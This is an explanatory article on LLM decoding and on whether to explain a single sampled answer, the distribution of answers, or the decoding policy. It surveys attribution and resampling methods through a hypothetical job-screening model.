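# Explaining one sampled response, the distribution of responses, or the decoding policy of a language model

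## Sampled answers and the three possible targets of an explanation

Given a stretch of text, a large language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots, coding assistants and automatic screening tools run on such models. Separate software turns the probabilities into an answer, typically by picking each piece at random with the model's probabilities as the odds. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question.

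Anyone who asks why a model gave some answer must therefore specify whether they want to explain the answer itself, the distribution of possible answers, or the decoding policy that selected that answer. Most people see only the answer. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models. One of them had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times to find its rarer behaviours.

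### From scores to a token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The vocabulary of tokens is fixed, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts its size in the tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Given a prompt, the network computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. Only the differences between logits affect the token probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

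The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides by the total, which makes the values sum to one. For a token v with logit z_v:

```
p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)
```

Aboulalaâ pictures the random draw of the next token as a dart thrown at a segment of length 1, which is cut into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The dart lands at a uniformly random point, and the token whose piece it hits comes next. The prompt and the model's training determine the lengths of the pieces, but the dart's position is a random number independent of both. *Heads or Tails* (2025) formalizes this separation with a sampling function that takes the next-token distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the whole run deterministic.

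The software appends the new token to the text, the network computes fresh logits for the longer text, and the draw repeats until a special end token comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The text that one run produces is the *response*. Its probability is a product of conditional probabilities, one per token, where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response:

```
P(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)
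```

A response of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9 given the tokens before it, has probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A response of several hundred tokens usually has a tiny probability, even when nothing in it is surprising.

The *output distribution* gives the probability of each text that a model could produce for a prompt under given settings. Often the exact wording doesn't matter, so one sorts the texts into outcomes of interest, such as "yes" and "no", and adds up the probabilities within each group to get the *outcome distribution*. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, estimate it by running the task many times with a fixed prompt and settings, sorting the responses by meaning, and counting the responses in each group. They describe a single response as one realisation of a random variable. The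 sorting can also go wrong, so they want it validated like any other part of the measurement.

### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

The *decoding policy* is the rule that turns next-token probabilities into a final answer. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes each decoding step as two choices. The decoder first chooses a distribution over tokens, which may differ from the model's own, and then either samples from that distribution or takes its most likely token.

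Temperature is the commonest way to reshape the distribution. It is a positive number T that divides the logits before the softmax:

```
p_T(v) ∝ exp(z_v / T)
```

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still have to be divided by their total to give probabilities. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower T widens the gaps between logits, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and as T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. A higher T makes the probabilities more even. Raising the model's original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result.

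Every token keeps some probability at any positive temperature, which can cause problems in long texts. Aboulalaâ gives an example in which implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step. A 500-token run is then almost certain to include at least one of them, and all the text after it has to continue from it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, which cuts off this low-probability tail. At each step the decoder keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets all other probabilities to zero, and rescales the remaining ones to sum to one. The set may contain a single token when that token has nearly all the probability, and hundreds when the probability is more spread out. Systems that use both settings conventionally apply temperature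 first.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling at random. It remains in wide use, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report on its Gemini models as an example. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable response, because a slightly less likely token can lead to a much more likely continuation. More probable text is also not always better. Holtzman and colleagues found that decoders designed to find high-probability text tend to produce bland repetition on open-ended tasks, which is one reason designers accept randomness.

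Greedy decoding is also not perfectly repeatable. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces changes in greedy output to this effect. When two tokens are nearly tied for the highest probability, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tests one prompt with Qwen3-8B, an open model. Greedy decoding in a batch of eight copies diverged at token 58 from the output of running the prompt alone, while three other batch arrangements reproduced that output exactly. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that such a divergence can happen but not how often.

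A decoding policy may also act on whole responses, as self-consistency does when it samples several answers and returns the most common one.

### The running example

Suppose a company screens job applications with a language model. The prompt contains the application and asks whether to invite the applicant to an interview, and the answer is a single token, either "yes", "no" or "unsure". Suppose also that for one applicant the logits of these tokens are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and that all other logits are low enough to ignore. Raising *e* to those powers gives weights of about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

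At T = 0.5 the logits double, which squares the weights to 36, 9 and 1. The probability of "no" is now 9/46, or about 0.20. With T back at 1 and top-p at 0.85, "yes" alone is below the threshold, but "yes" and "no" together reach 0.9, so "unsure" is excluded.

| Decoding policy | "yes" | "no" | "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| T = 0.5, no truncation | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
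| T = 1, top-p 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always returns "yes" here. The rounding problem doesn't affect this, because "yes" is twice as probable as "no". Temperature and top-p can also interact. At T = 0.5, a top-p threshold of 0.75 would leave only "yes", so sampling would give the same result as greedy decoding.

The recorded answer was "no". If the segment is ordered "yes", "no", "unsure", and T was 1 with no truncation, the random draw fell between 0.6 and 0.9.

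The one-token answer is a large simplification because it reduces the output distribution to three numbers, which anyone with access to the logits can read after a single pass through the network. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also relies on one-token answers. Its models choose between two short scenarios by answering "1" or "2", and the probabilities of those two tokens directly give the strength of the preference. With human subjects, a researcher would have to ask the question repeatedly and count the answers.

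However, the probability in a log can differ from the probability with which a token was sampled. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, point out that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a common program for running models, typically report log-probabilities at T = 1 regardless of the sampling temperature. If the screening tool had sampled at T = 0.5, its log could show a probability of 0.3 for a "no" that actually had a 0.2 chance of being sampled.

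*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real experiment similar to the invented one. The researchers had Qwen3-8B decide, yes or no, whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They ran each prompt 100 times, at a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95, and selected eight prompts on which the answers varied. The model answered "yes" to these prompts 46.3 percent of the time on average. Because the researchers selected the prompts for their variability, this average doesn't show how often screening decisions vary in general, but the experiment does show that the same model can both invite and reject a candidate with the same résumé.

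### Three questions about one "no"

The rejected applicant who asks why the model's output was "no" may be asking what in the application favoured this "no". The target of the explanation is then the response, the single token that was sampled. A good answer would identify parts of the application, perhaps a gap in employment or a missing certificate, that made "no" more probable.

The question could also be why the model answers "no" three times in ten. The target is then the output distribution, and the recorded "no" is one draw from it. An answer would have to explain all the probabilities, including the 0.6 for "yes", and why this application produces 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when another might produce 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01.

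The applicant could also be asking why the company set the system up so that "no" was a possible answer, which is a question about the decoding policy. With the same logits for the same application, the model would have returned "yes" under greedy decoding. Sampling at a lower temperature could also have changed the answer. A random draw of 0.7 gives "no" at T = 1 but "yes" at T = 0.5, where the interval for "yes" extends to 0.78. An explanation would cite the decoding settings and the people who chose them or left them at their defaults.

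Explaining a response differs from explaining the distribution of responses when the response is sampled. Under greedy decoding, the distribution after decoding puts all its weight on one answer, so the two explanations are nearly the same. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) explicitly distinguish these two targets for longer outputs. Their method explains the particular reasoning steps that a user might see, and they contrast it with work on the distribution over possible steps.

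### Chain of thought, resampling and attribution

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The decoder samples this text token by token, like any other text, so the reasoning may differ between two runs on the same application. The reasoning, any actions and the final answer from one run together form a *trajectory*.

*Resampling* means keeping a trajectory up to some point and generating the rest again many times. Each new continuation is a *rollout*, and the share of rollouts that end in "no" estimates the probability of "no" from that point. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applied the idea at each token of a text to find single tokens that change the outcome, while Macar and colleagues resample at each sentence of the reasoning. The running example has no reasoning to keep, so resampling just means asking the question again.

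An *attribution* is a set of scores that measure how much each part of the input, or of the earlier text, contributed to a chosen quantity. The simplest method removes one part at a time and records how much the quantity changes. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, call this leave-one-out. If deleting a line about an employment gap lowered the probability of "no" from 0.3 to 0.15, that line would score 0.15. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, prefer to divide the response's probability given the full prompt by its probability when one prompt token could have been anything, then take the logarithm.

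An attribution depends on which quantity is chosen. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the preceding words can receive credit for predicting "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which the model had just produced. If those words are held fixed and only words in the prompt can receive credit, it goes to "black". Both attributions can be correct. Nguyen concludes that attribution scores have no settled meaning until the analyst names the output to explain, the model score to measure, the process that generated the text, the parts to hold fixed and the parts that may receive credit. For the applicant's "no", the score could be the log-probability of that one token, the gap between "yes" and "no", or the probability of "no" after temperature and truncation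 are applied. The same line of the application may receive different attribution scores depending on which of these is used.

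## The case for explaining the response that was given

The case for explaining the response is that a user reads one text and lives with its consequences, so that text is what needs explaining. The rejected applicant received a "no". Other runs might have produced a "yes", but nobody read or acted on them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who has a language model answer questions from news articles and then wants to know which sentences, if any, led to a particular statement. The question is about that statement, not about others the model might have made.

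*Contributive* attribution identifies the text that caused a model to produce a statement, and *corroborative* attribution identifies text that supports the statement. When a model misreads a source, there may be no text that supports the resulting statement, even though the misread source contributed to it. All the methods in this section do contributive attribution. If one of them singles out a line of the application, that line made "no" more likely, but it may not have been a good reason to reject the applicant.

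### Measuring a fixed response

Explaining the given response is also practical because, once its tokens are fixed, nothing remains to be drawn at random. An analyst runs the prompt and response through the network together, reads off the probability of each response token, and adds the logarithms. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) treats the log-probability of a given response as a deterministic function of the prompt. The log-probability of the recorded "no" is ln 0.3, or −1.20. Deleting the line about an employment gap, which halved that probability in the earlier example, lowers the log-probability to −1.90, so the line scores 0.69 on this scale each time the calculation is run.

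Estimating the same effect by sampling would take hundreds of runs, and it would not work for a response of several hundred tokens, because the model might never produce exactly that text again. Computing the log-probability still takes one forward pass for a response of that length.

The analyst, however, needs access to the model's log-probabilities, which the company may have but the applicant does not. Repeating the analysis can also give slightly different results, because the rounding differences that can change greedy output also shift log-probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues prevented this by forcing deterministic settings, which slowed the calculations.

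Scoring every token by deletion takes one pass per token, which can require too much computation for long prompts. Liaw and colleagues estimate all these scores at once, using a number of model evaluations that depends on the acceptable error and not on the length of the prompt. They prove that, in their formal setting, no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between many parts of the prompt have little effect. The method also requires access to the model's weights, because it computes gradients through the network. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model.

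Holding the response fixed can also expose effects that are hard to see in sampled text. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two open models stories about ethical disputes, with and without a suggestion that the story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent in one model and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent in the other. In 500 responses from each model, they found only 4 and 113 that explicitly mentioned the suggestion. They then ran the same response through the model under both prompts and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. In a story about a delayed flight, editing the model's internals to imitate removing the suggestion made it more likely to write that the cabin crew had treated the author "unfairly". Anyone comparing two separately sampled responses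 would struggle to tell such a shift from ordinary variation in wording.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues built ContextCite, an early method of this kind. It splits the context into sources, usually sentences, and creates random versions of the context in which each source has an even chance of being left out. For each version, it computes the probability p of the original response and converts it to log(p/(1−p)), which suits a linear model better because it can take any value. It then fits a linear model that predicts this number from which sources are present. Each source's weight in the fitted model is its attribution score.

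The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of passes low. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) later used the same procedure to score single tokens.

In the most convincing test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context that hijacked the model's response, so they knew the right answer in advance, which is rare in work on attribution. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

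ContextCite can also explain a single sentence of the response. To do this, it holds the earlier part of the response fixed and measures the probability of the chosen sentence. But it scores only the context, not the earlier part of the response.

### AttriCoT and local causality

That gap matters for models that reason before they answer, because each reasoning step becomes input to later steps. Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, scores the prompt and the reasoning together. It targets what they call *local causality*, the effects that earlier parts of one specific chain of thought have on its later parts. They distinguish local causality from the distributional effects that resampling measures and from internal causality, which is how the model's internal representation of one thought affects its representation of a later one.

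The method first divides the prompt and the output into units. Prompts are split into sentences or lines, and the reasoning and final answer at blank lines, with neighbouring units merged if there are more than 100. AttriCoT then deletes one unit at a time, runs the shortened text through the model, and records the average log-probability per token of every later unit. Finally, it fits a linear structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each express one variable in terms of its possible causes. The equation for output unit t is

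```
s_t = γ_t + Σ_i α_(i,t)·I(x_i) + Σ_(j<t) β_(j,t)·I(y_j) + u_t
```

Here s_t is the average log-probability of the unit, the x_i are prompt units, the y_j are earlier output units, and I equals 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is deleted. The term γ_t is a constant, and u_t covers whatever the equation leaves out. The coefficients α and β are the influence scores. They form a matrix with a row for each influencing unit and a column for each influenced output unit. Because one pass gives the log-probabilities of all later units, the number of passes grows only linearly with the number of units.

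In the default version, the regression adds less than the term "structural causal model" suggests. Deleting one unit at a time gives just enough data to solve the equations exactly. Without the optional penalty, which Wei and colleagues left out of their experiments, each coefficient is the fall in log-probability when that unit is deleted. The linear model matters only when some passes delete two units together.

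Suppose the screening model had reasoned before answering. The application says "Not employed since March 2024". The model writes "The applicant has been out of work for a long time", then "The role needs recent experience", then "no". Deleting the line about employment makes the first reasoning step much less probable, but it may barely change the probability of "no", because the reasoning that restates the gap is still there. In that case, the matrix has a large entry from the application to the first step, another from that step to "no", and almost nothing directly from the application to "no". Someone who read only the last column would wrongly conclude that the employment gap didn't matter.

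Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with the masking method of Thought Anchors, which also removes one sentence at a time but measures the change in the whole next-token distribution, as KL divergence. If removing a sentence moved probability from "unsure" to "yes" and left "no" at 0.3, the KL divergence would be positive but the AttriCoT score for "no" would be zero, which is the right result for explaining the "no" that was given.

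The comparison used four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets covering mathematics, specialist knowledge and logic puzzles. For each output unit, the researchers ranked the earlier units by score, deleted the top-ranked ones, up to 20 percent of the total, and plotted the fall in log-probability. A better ranking produces a faster fall and so a larger area under this *perturbation curve*. They also had language models rank the units when prompted to do so. These are the areas on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the better variant of Thought Anchors and the best prompted ranking for each model:

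| Model | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors masking | Best prompted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT beats masking by 3 to 19 percent on GSM8K and by 9 to 21 percent on three of the other datasets. On the logic puzzles its lead is below 4 percent, and for Qwen3-8B masking does better, by a margin well within the statistical error.

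The test favours AttriCoT, though, because it deletes units and records the fall in log-probability, which is how AttriCoT produces its ranking. When only one unit is deleted, AttriCoT's first choice has the largest effect by construction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own version of the test, calling leave-one-out an "oracle" for single deletions. AttriCoT's lead over Thought Anchors therefore doesn't show that it is better at finding what drove the reasoning. Its much larger lead over prompting is more informative, since it suggests that language models are poor judges of which steps a text depends on.

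The matrices also show that a step's influence drops quickly over the next few steps and then levels off into a long tail. The prompt matters most at the start of the output, then less, and then more again somewhere past the middle. Wei and colleagues interpret this rise as the model checking its answer against the question, but they have not yet tested that interpretation.

### The probabilistic attribution score

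Shilpika and colleagues also fix the response, but they don't delete anything. With prompt p, response r and a token at position μ, their score is

```
A_μ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with position μ unknown) ]
```

The numerator takes one pass. The denominator is an average over every token v that could stand at that position, weighted by how well v fits the rest of the prompt:

```
P(r | p with position μ unknown) = Σ_v P(r | p with v at μ) · B(v)
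```

This averaging is called *marginalising out* the token. The difficulty is the weight B(v), the probability of v given the text on both sides of it, because a language model only predicts from left to right. Bayes' rule gives the missing probability in terms of ones that the model does provide:

```
B(v) = P(v | before) · P(after | before, v) / Σ_w P(w | before) · P(after | before, w)
```

Here "before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of the position, and w runs over the whole vocabulary. Every factor on the right is a product of ordinary next-token probabilities.

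Suppose the application says that the applicant "was dismissed", and the only plausible alternative is "was promoted". Given only the preceding text, the model assigns "dismissed" a probability of 0.2 and "promoted" 0.8. The rest of the application describes a long search for work, which is 16 times as probable after "dismissed" as after "promoted". The weights become 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. If the probability of "no" is 0.3 with "dismissed" and 0.05 with "promoted", the denominator is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the score is ln(0.3/0.25), or 0.18. If the rest of the application had given no clue, the denominator would have been 0.10 and the score 1.10. The score measures what a word adds to the surrounding text, so it is low for a word that the reader could have guessed.

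A negative score means the response would have been more probable, on average, with the token unknown. In one prompt, part of the word "Passage" had a negative score and the model's answer was muddled. When the researchers changed the word to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

They calculated scores for seven prompts and eight models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters. As a check, they replaced prompt tokens with likely alternatives and generated new responses. The models produced the original response less often when the replaced token had a high score, so the scores carry some information about what the model would write, not only about the probability of a fixed text. On six of the models, the method usually did better than five older attribution methods or came close to them. But seven prompts is a small sample, and the method takes a lot of computation because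 the sum covers the entire vocabulary at each position. They suggest restricting the sum to the most probable tokens.

With top-p sampling, they ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent response. In the screening example, that response would almost certainly be "yes", so the rejected applicant would receive an explanation of an answer that somebody else got. The formula works equally well for "no", and someone who defends the method because people are affected by the response they receive should apply it to that response.

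### Contexts the model would never write

One objection is that deleting a step can leave a text that the model would hardly ever produce. If AttriCoT removes "Let n be the number of months" and keeps "so n = 26", the log-probability may fall because the text has become strange and not because the missing step was important.

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020), Kim, Yi and colleagues showed this effect in models that classify film reviews. Replacing a comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with a blank token reduced the predicted probability of a positive review from 0.979 to 0.890, although the comma expresses no opinion. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that explanations that rely on inputs unlike anything in the model's training are "socially misaligned", because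 they violate people's expectations of an explanation.

Kim and colleagues addressed this by marginalising out the token, which reduced the average score of neutral words from 0.175 to 0.053. Shilpika and colleagues later did the same for generated text. This is a good reply for single tokens, but it doesn't extend easily to whole reasoning steps, because a step of thirty tokens has far too many alternatives to sum over. One can sample some of them, but then the explanation depends on sampling.

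The strength of the objection also depends on what is deleted. An application without its line about an employment gap is still an ordinary application. Im and colleagues also avoid strange prompts, by comparing two that a user could really have written. But they score a fixed response under both prompts, and it can be unnatural under the one that didn't produce it. The objection is strongest for AttriCoT's deletions in the middle of a chain of thought, where later steps refer back to the missing one.

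### What a low score can hide

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If two sentences state the same fact, both may score close to zero because deleting either leaves the other in place. Chains of thought also contain a lot of text that can be removed without changing the answer. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) removed steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems for as long as the model still reached the right answer in at least four of five attempts. On average, only 18 to 31 percent of the steps remained, counting just the part of the reasoning that was needed to reach the answer in the first place.

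Deleting pairs of units as well as single units should help, but it improved AttriCoT's results on GSM8K by less than 1 percent. A linear model cannot fully represent a case in which either of two steps is enough, and Wei and colleagues list this limited expressiveness as a weakness of the method. ContextCite handles duplicates better because it removes about half the sentences each time, so both copies are often missing together, but this also damages the text more.

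The model may also have learned the fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three open models further on cybersecurity texts and compared attributions from four methods, including ContextCite, before and after. The rankings of context passages changed considerably, with an average agreement of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Using the scores to tell whether a passage contained material from the extra training gave results close to chance.

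Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would expect it, since if the model relied on its training, the context did not contribute and a low score is correct. That reply holds for contributive attribution, but a low score does not prove that the fact was irrelevant. If the application mentions that the applicant's university lost its accreditation, and the model had already learned this in training, the line may score zero even though the fact weighed heavily against the applicant.

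### The missing draw

The most serious objection is that none of these scores uses the random draw. Suppose two people submit identical applications, and one gets "yes" and the other "no". An analyst who calculates the attribution for "no" will get the same result in both cases, although only one applicant was rejected. The analyst could have done the calculation before either run. The scores identify what raised the probability of "no", but they can't explain why "no" came out when "yes" was twice as likely.

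Defenders can reply that they never promised this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a good score by how well it predicts the effect of removing a source, and Liaw and colleagues set themselves the same task. The scores meet that definition. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use words such as "led to" and "caused", which an applicant could easily take as explaining why the answer was "no" and not "yes". It is a separate question whether anything could explain a chance outcome in that way.

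A more modest defence is that the applicant can still use the explanation. It is useful to learn that the employment gap doubled the probability of rejection, however much the random draw contributed. It is more useful to learn the effect on "yes" as well, because a line that raises "no" from 0.15 to 0.3 might take the difference from "yes" or only from "unsure". The same two passes through the network provide all of these probabilities when the answer is one token, but when it is a page of reasoning, the alternatives are unknown until someone samples them.

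## The case for explaining the distribution of responses

Running the screening prompt a thousand times will give about 600 "yes" answers, 300 "no" and 100 "unsure". Another thousand runs will give the answers in a different order but in nearly the same proportions. The case for explaining the distribution is that the model, the prompt and the settings determine these proportions, whereas each single answer also depends on the random draw.

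One response is also poor evidence about the model that produced it. The recorded "no" could have come from a model that rejects this applicant 95 times in 100, or only once in 100. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should judge a model that gives a wrong answer 1 percent of the time differently from one that always gives it. One researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues said that a single output from one model could also have come from another, and called this "a huge problem" for improving prompts.

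### From texts to outcomes

How widely a model's responses appear to vary depends on which texts the analyst counts as the same. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, to name the best music album ever and say why in exactly 20 words. Fifty runs at a temperature of 0.8 produced 27 different texts, but all of them named *The Dark Side of the Moon*. An analyst who grouped these responses by album would find no variation.

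The choice of map can also decide whether a model looks right or wrong. In another of their experiments, a borrower earns €60,000 a year and pays €24,000 on debts, which is 40 percent of income and counts as medium risk under the rules in the prompt. When the model had to give the classification before the explanation, some responses opened with "High risk" and then corrected this to medium. These responses are errors if the analyst counts only the first label, but the model was right every time if the analyst reads to the end. A bank needs the first map if its software stores the first line of the response, and the second if its loan officers read the whole text.

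Entropy is a common measure of spread. For outcomes with probabilities p_i, it is

```
H = −Σ_i p_i · log₂ p_i
```

The entropy H is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and 2^H can be read as an effective number of outcomes. The screening probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 1.30 bits, or about 2.5 effective outcomes. If the company treats "unsure" as a rejection, the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy falls to 0.97 bits.

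Merging outcomes can also hide causes. Suppose that deleting the line about the employment gap lowers the chance of "no" from 0.3 to 0.15 and raises the chance of "unsure" from 0.1 to 0.25. The line doubled the chance of a "no" on the three-outcome map, but it had no effect on the two-outcome map because the chance of not being invited is 0.4 with or without it.

For longer texts, there may be no obvious map. One interviewee asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet, and got stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. She wondered whether such stories count as similar. Reif and colleagues conclude that language has no agreed units of variation, so a person has to decide what matters before any measure can be useful.

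Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, was an early general answer to this problem. Park and Cho's *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* describes the method as grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups. Because this often needs many samples, the paper proposes a sampler that steers away from meanings it has already produced.

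Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, object that semantic entropy still reduces the whole distribution to one number. That may be enough to flag a question on which a model is unsure, but an applicant can't learn much from it. If "yes" had a probability of 0.1 and "unsure" 0.6, the entropy would still be 1.30 bits, although the applicant's prospects would be far worse.

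### The Monte Carlo framework

Garcia-Lorite and Merino's framework, from October 2026, keeps all the probabilities. It estimates the outcome distribution by Monte Carlo, meaning repeated random sampling. The analyst then changes something in the prompt, estimates the distribution again and measures the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If deleting a line moved the screening probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1, the distance would be 0.15, the amount of probability that moved from the second outcome to the first.

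In this framework, explaining a model's responses means identifying how much probability a change in the prompt moved, and to which responses. When the model had to name one album and nothing else, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90 percent of runs at a temperature of 0.8, and *Abbey Road* in the rest. When the prompt included the user's age, *Abbey Road* became more likely as the age rose, and it became the most likely choice between the ages of 60 and 70 at all three temperatures tested. A single response could not have revealed this pattern, because the model sometimes chose *Abbey Road* even when the prompt gave no age.

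The method needs only the responses, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. But the same experiments show that the proportions also depend on the prompt. When the researchers asked the open question and got ranked lists, *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* led, and *The Dark Side of the Moon* usually came third or fourth. When they put "I am nigerian" in the same prompt as the question instead of in an earlier one, the number of possible albums fell from several to one. An explanation of the 0.3 chance of "no" therefore applies to the screening prompt exactly as the company sends it.

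### Forking Paths Analysis

The proportions of final answers don't show where in the reasoning an answer was settled. In 2024, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* introduced a method for finding that point and applied it to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

The method starts from one response, called the *base path*, usually produced by greedy decoding. At each position t, the analyst lists the tokens that could have come next, and keeps those with a probability of at least 5 percent. The model then writes 30 continuations from each of these tokens, and a second model extracts the final answers. This gives an outcome distribution o_(t,w) for each candidate token w. Weighting them by the tokens' probabilities gives the outcome distribution at that position:

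```
o_t = Σ_w p(w | x, y₁…y_(t−1)) · o_(t,w)
```

Suppose the screening model reasons before answering and has written "The applicant has". The next token is equally likely to be "been" or "strong". Half the continuations from "been" end in "no", but only a tenth of those from "strong" do. The probability of ending in "no" from this position is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. It rises to 0.5 if the base path continues with "been" and falls to 0.1 if it continues with "strong". These two values average to 0.3, so the direction in which the curve will move can't be predicted before the token is drawn. A sudden jump in the curve therefore marks a draw that mattered to the outcome.

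Change-point detection finds such jumps automatically. It reduces each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start. It then fits straight segments to the resulting curve and compares the hypotheses of no break and at least one break. The researchers accepted a break if the evidence favoured it by more than nine to one. They analysed 30 questions in each of seven tasks and found breaks in 63 percent of the responses to a letter puzzle, 43 percent of those to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and none of those to a simple puzzle about coin flips.

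One example is a question that depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and the distribution concentrated on Mia Sara, an actress born on the same day in 1967. Continuing from "Robin" at that position led to a completely different distribution. The model's confidence in its answer was about 40 percent at the first token and almost 100 percent by the end of the response. Measuring confidence only at the final answer would not have shown that it came from sampling one early token.

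Even when the curve is flat, a less likely token might have led to a different answer if it had been drawn. The researchers therefore also estimated the chance of completing a response without drawing a token that changes the outcome distribution by more than a set amount. This chance averaged between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task, which strongly supports looking beyond one response, at least for GPT-3.5.

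The analysis used about a million tokens per base path, and with only 30 continuations per token, some of the movement in the curves was noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise by repeating the analysis on two open models with 8 billion parameters, using 200 continuations per token or sentence, and 1,000 for a few questions. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes only at a few forks. The remaining error shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, as expected of sampling error. A probability of 0.5 estimated from 30 runs is typically off by about 0.09, and from 200 runs by about 0.035. Small wiggles in the older plots are therefore not evidence that the model was sensitive to every token, but a collapse like the one at "Mia" is much too large to be noise.

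Smoothness also reduces the number of continuations the method needs, because neighbouring positions carry much of the same information. Bigelow and colleagues split the curve at its change points and pool the answers within each segment, so 30 continuations are about as informative as 100. But at the largest forks, smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw data. They tested only multiple-choice questions with fairly short reasoning, so results may differ on longer or more open tasks.

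### Whether the distribution is present inside the model

If a model's internal state partway through a text already reflected the chances of each final answer, the distribution would be more than a summary of many runs. Zur and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2 3B, a small open model. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the outcome distribution from the model's internal activations at one token. As a control, they fitted another probe to Gemma-2 2B's activations on the same text. Both models' activations could represent what the text said, but only Llama's could contain information specific to Llama.

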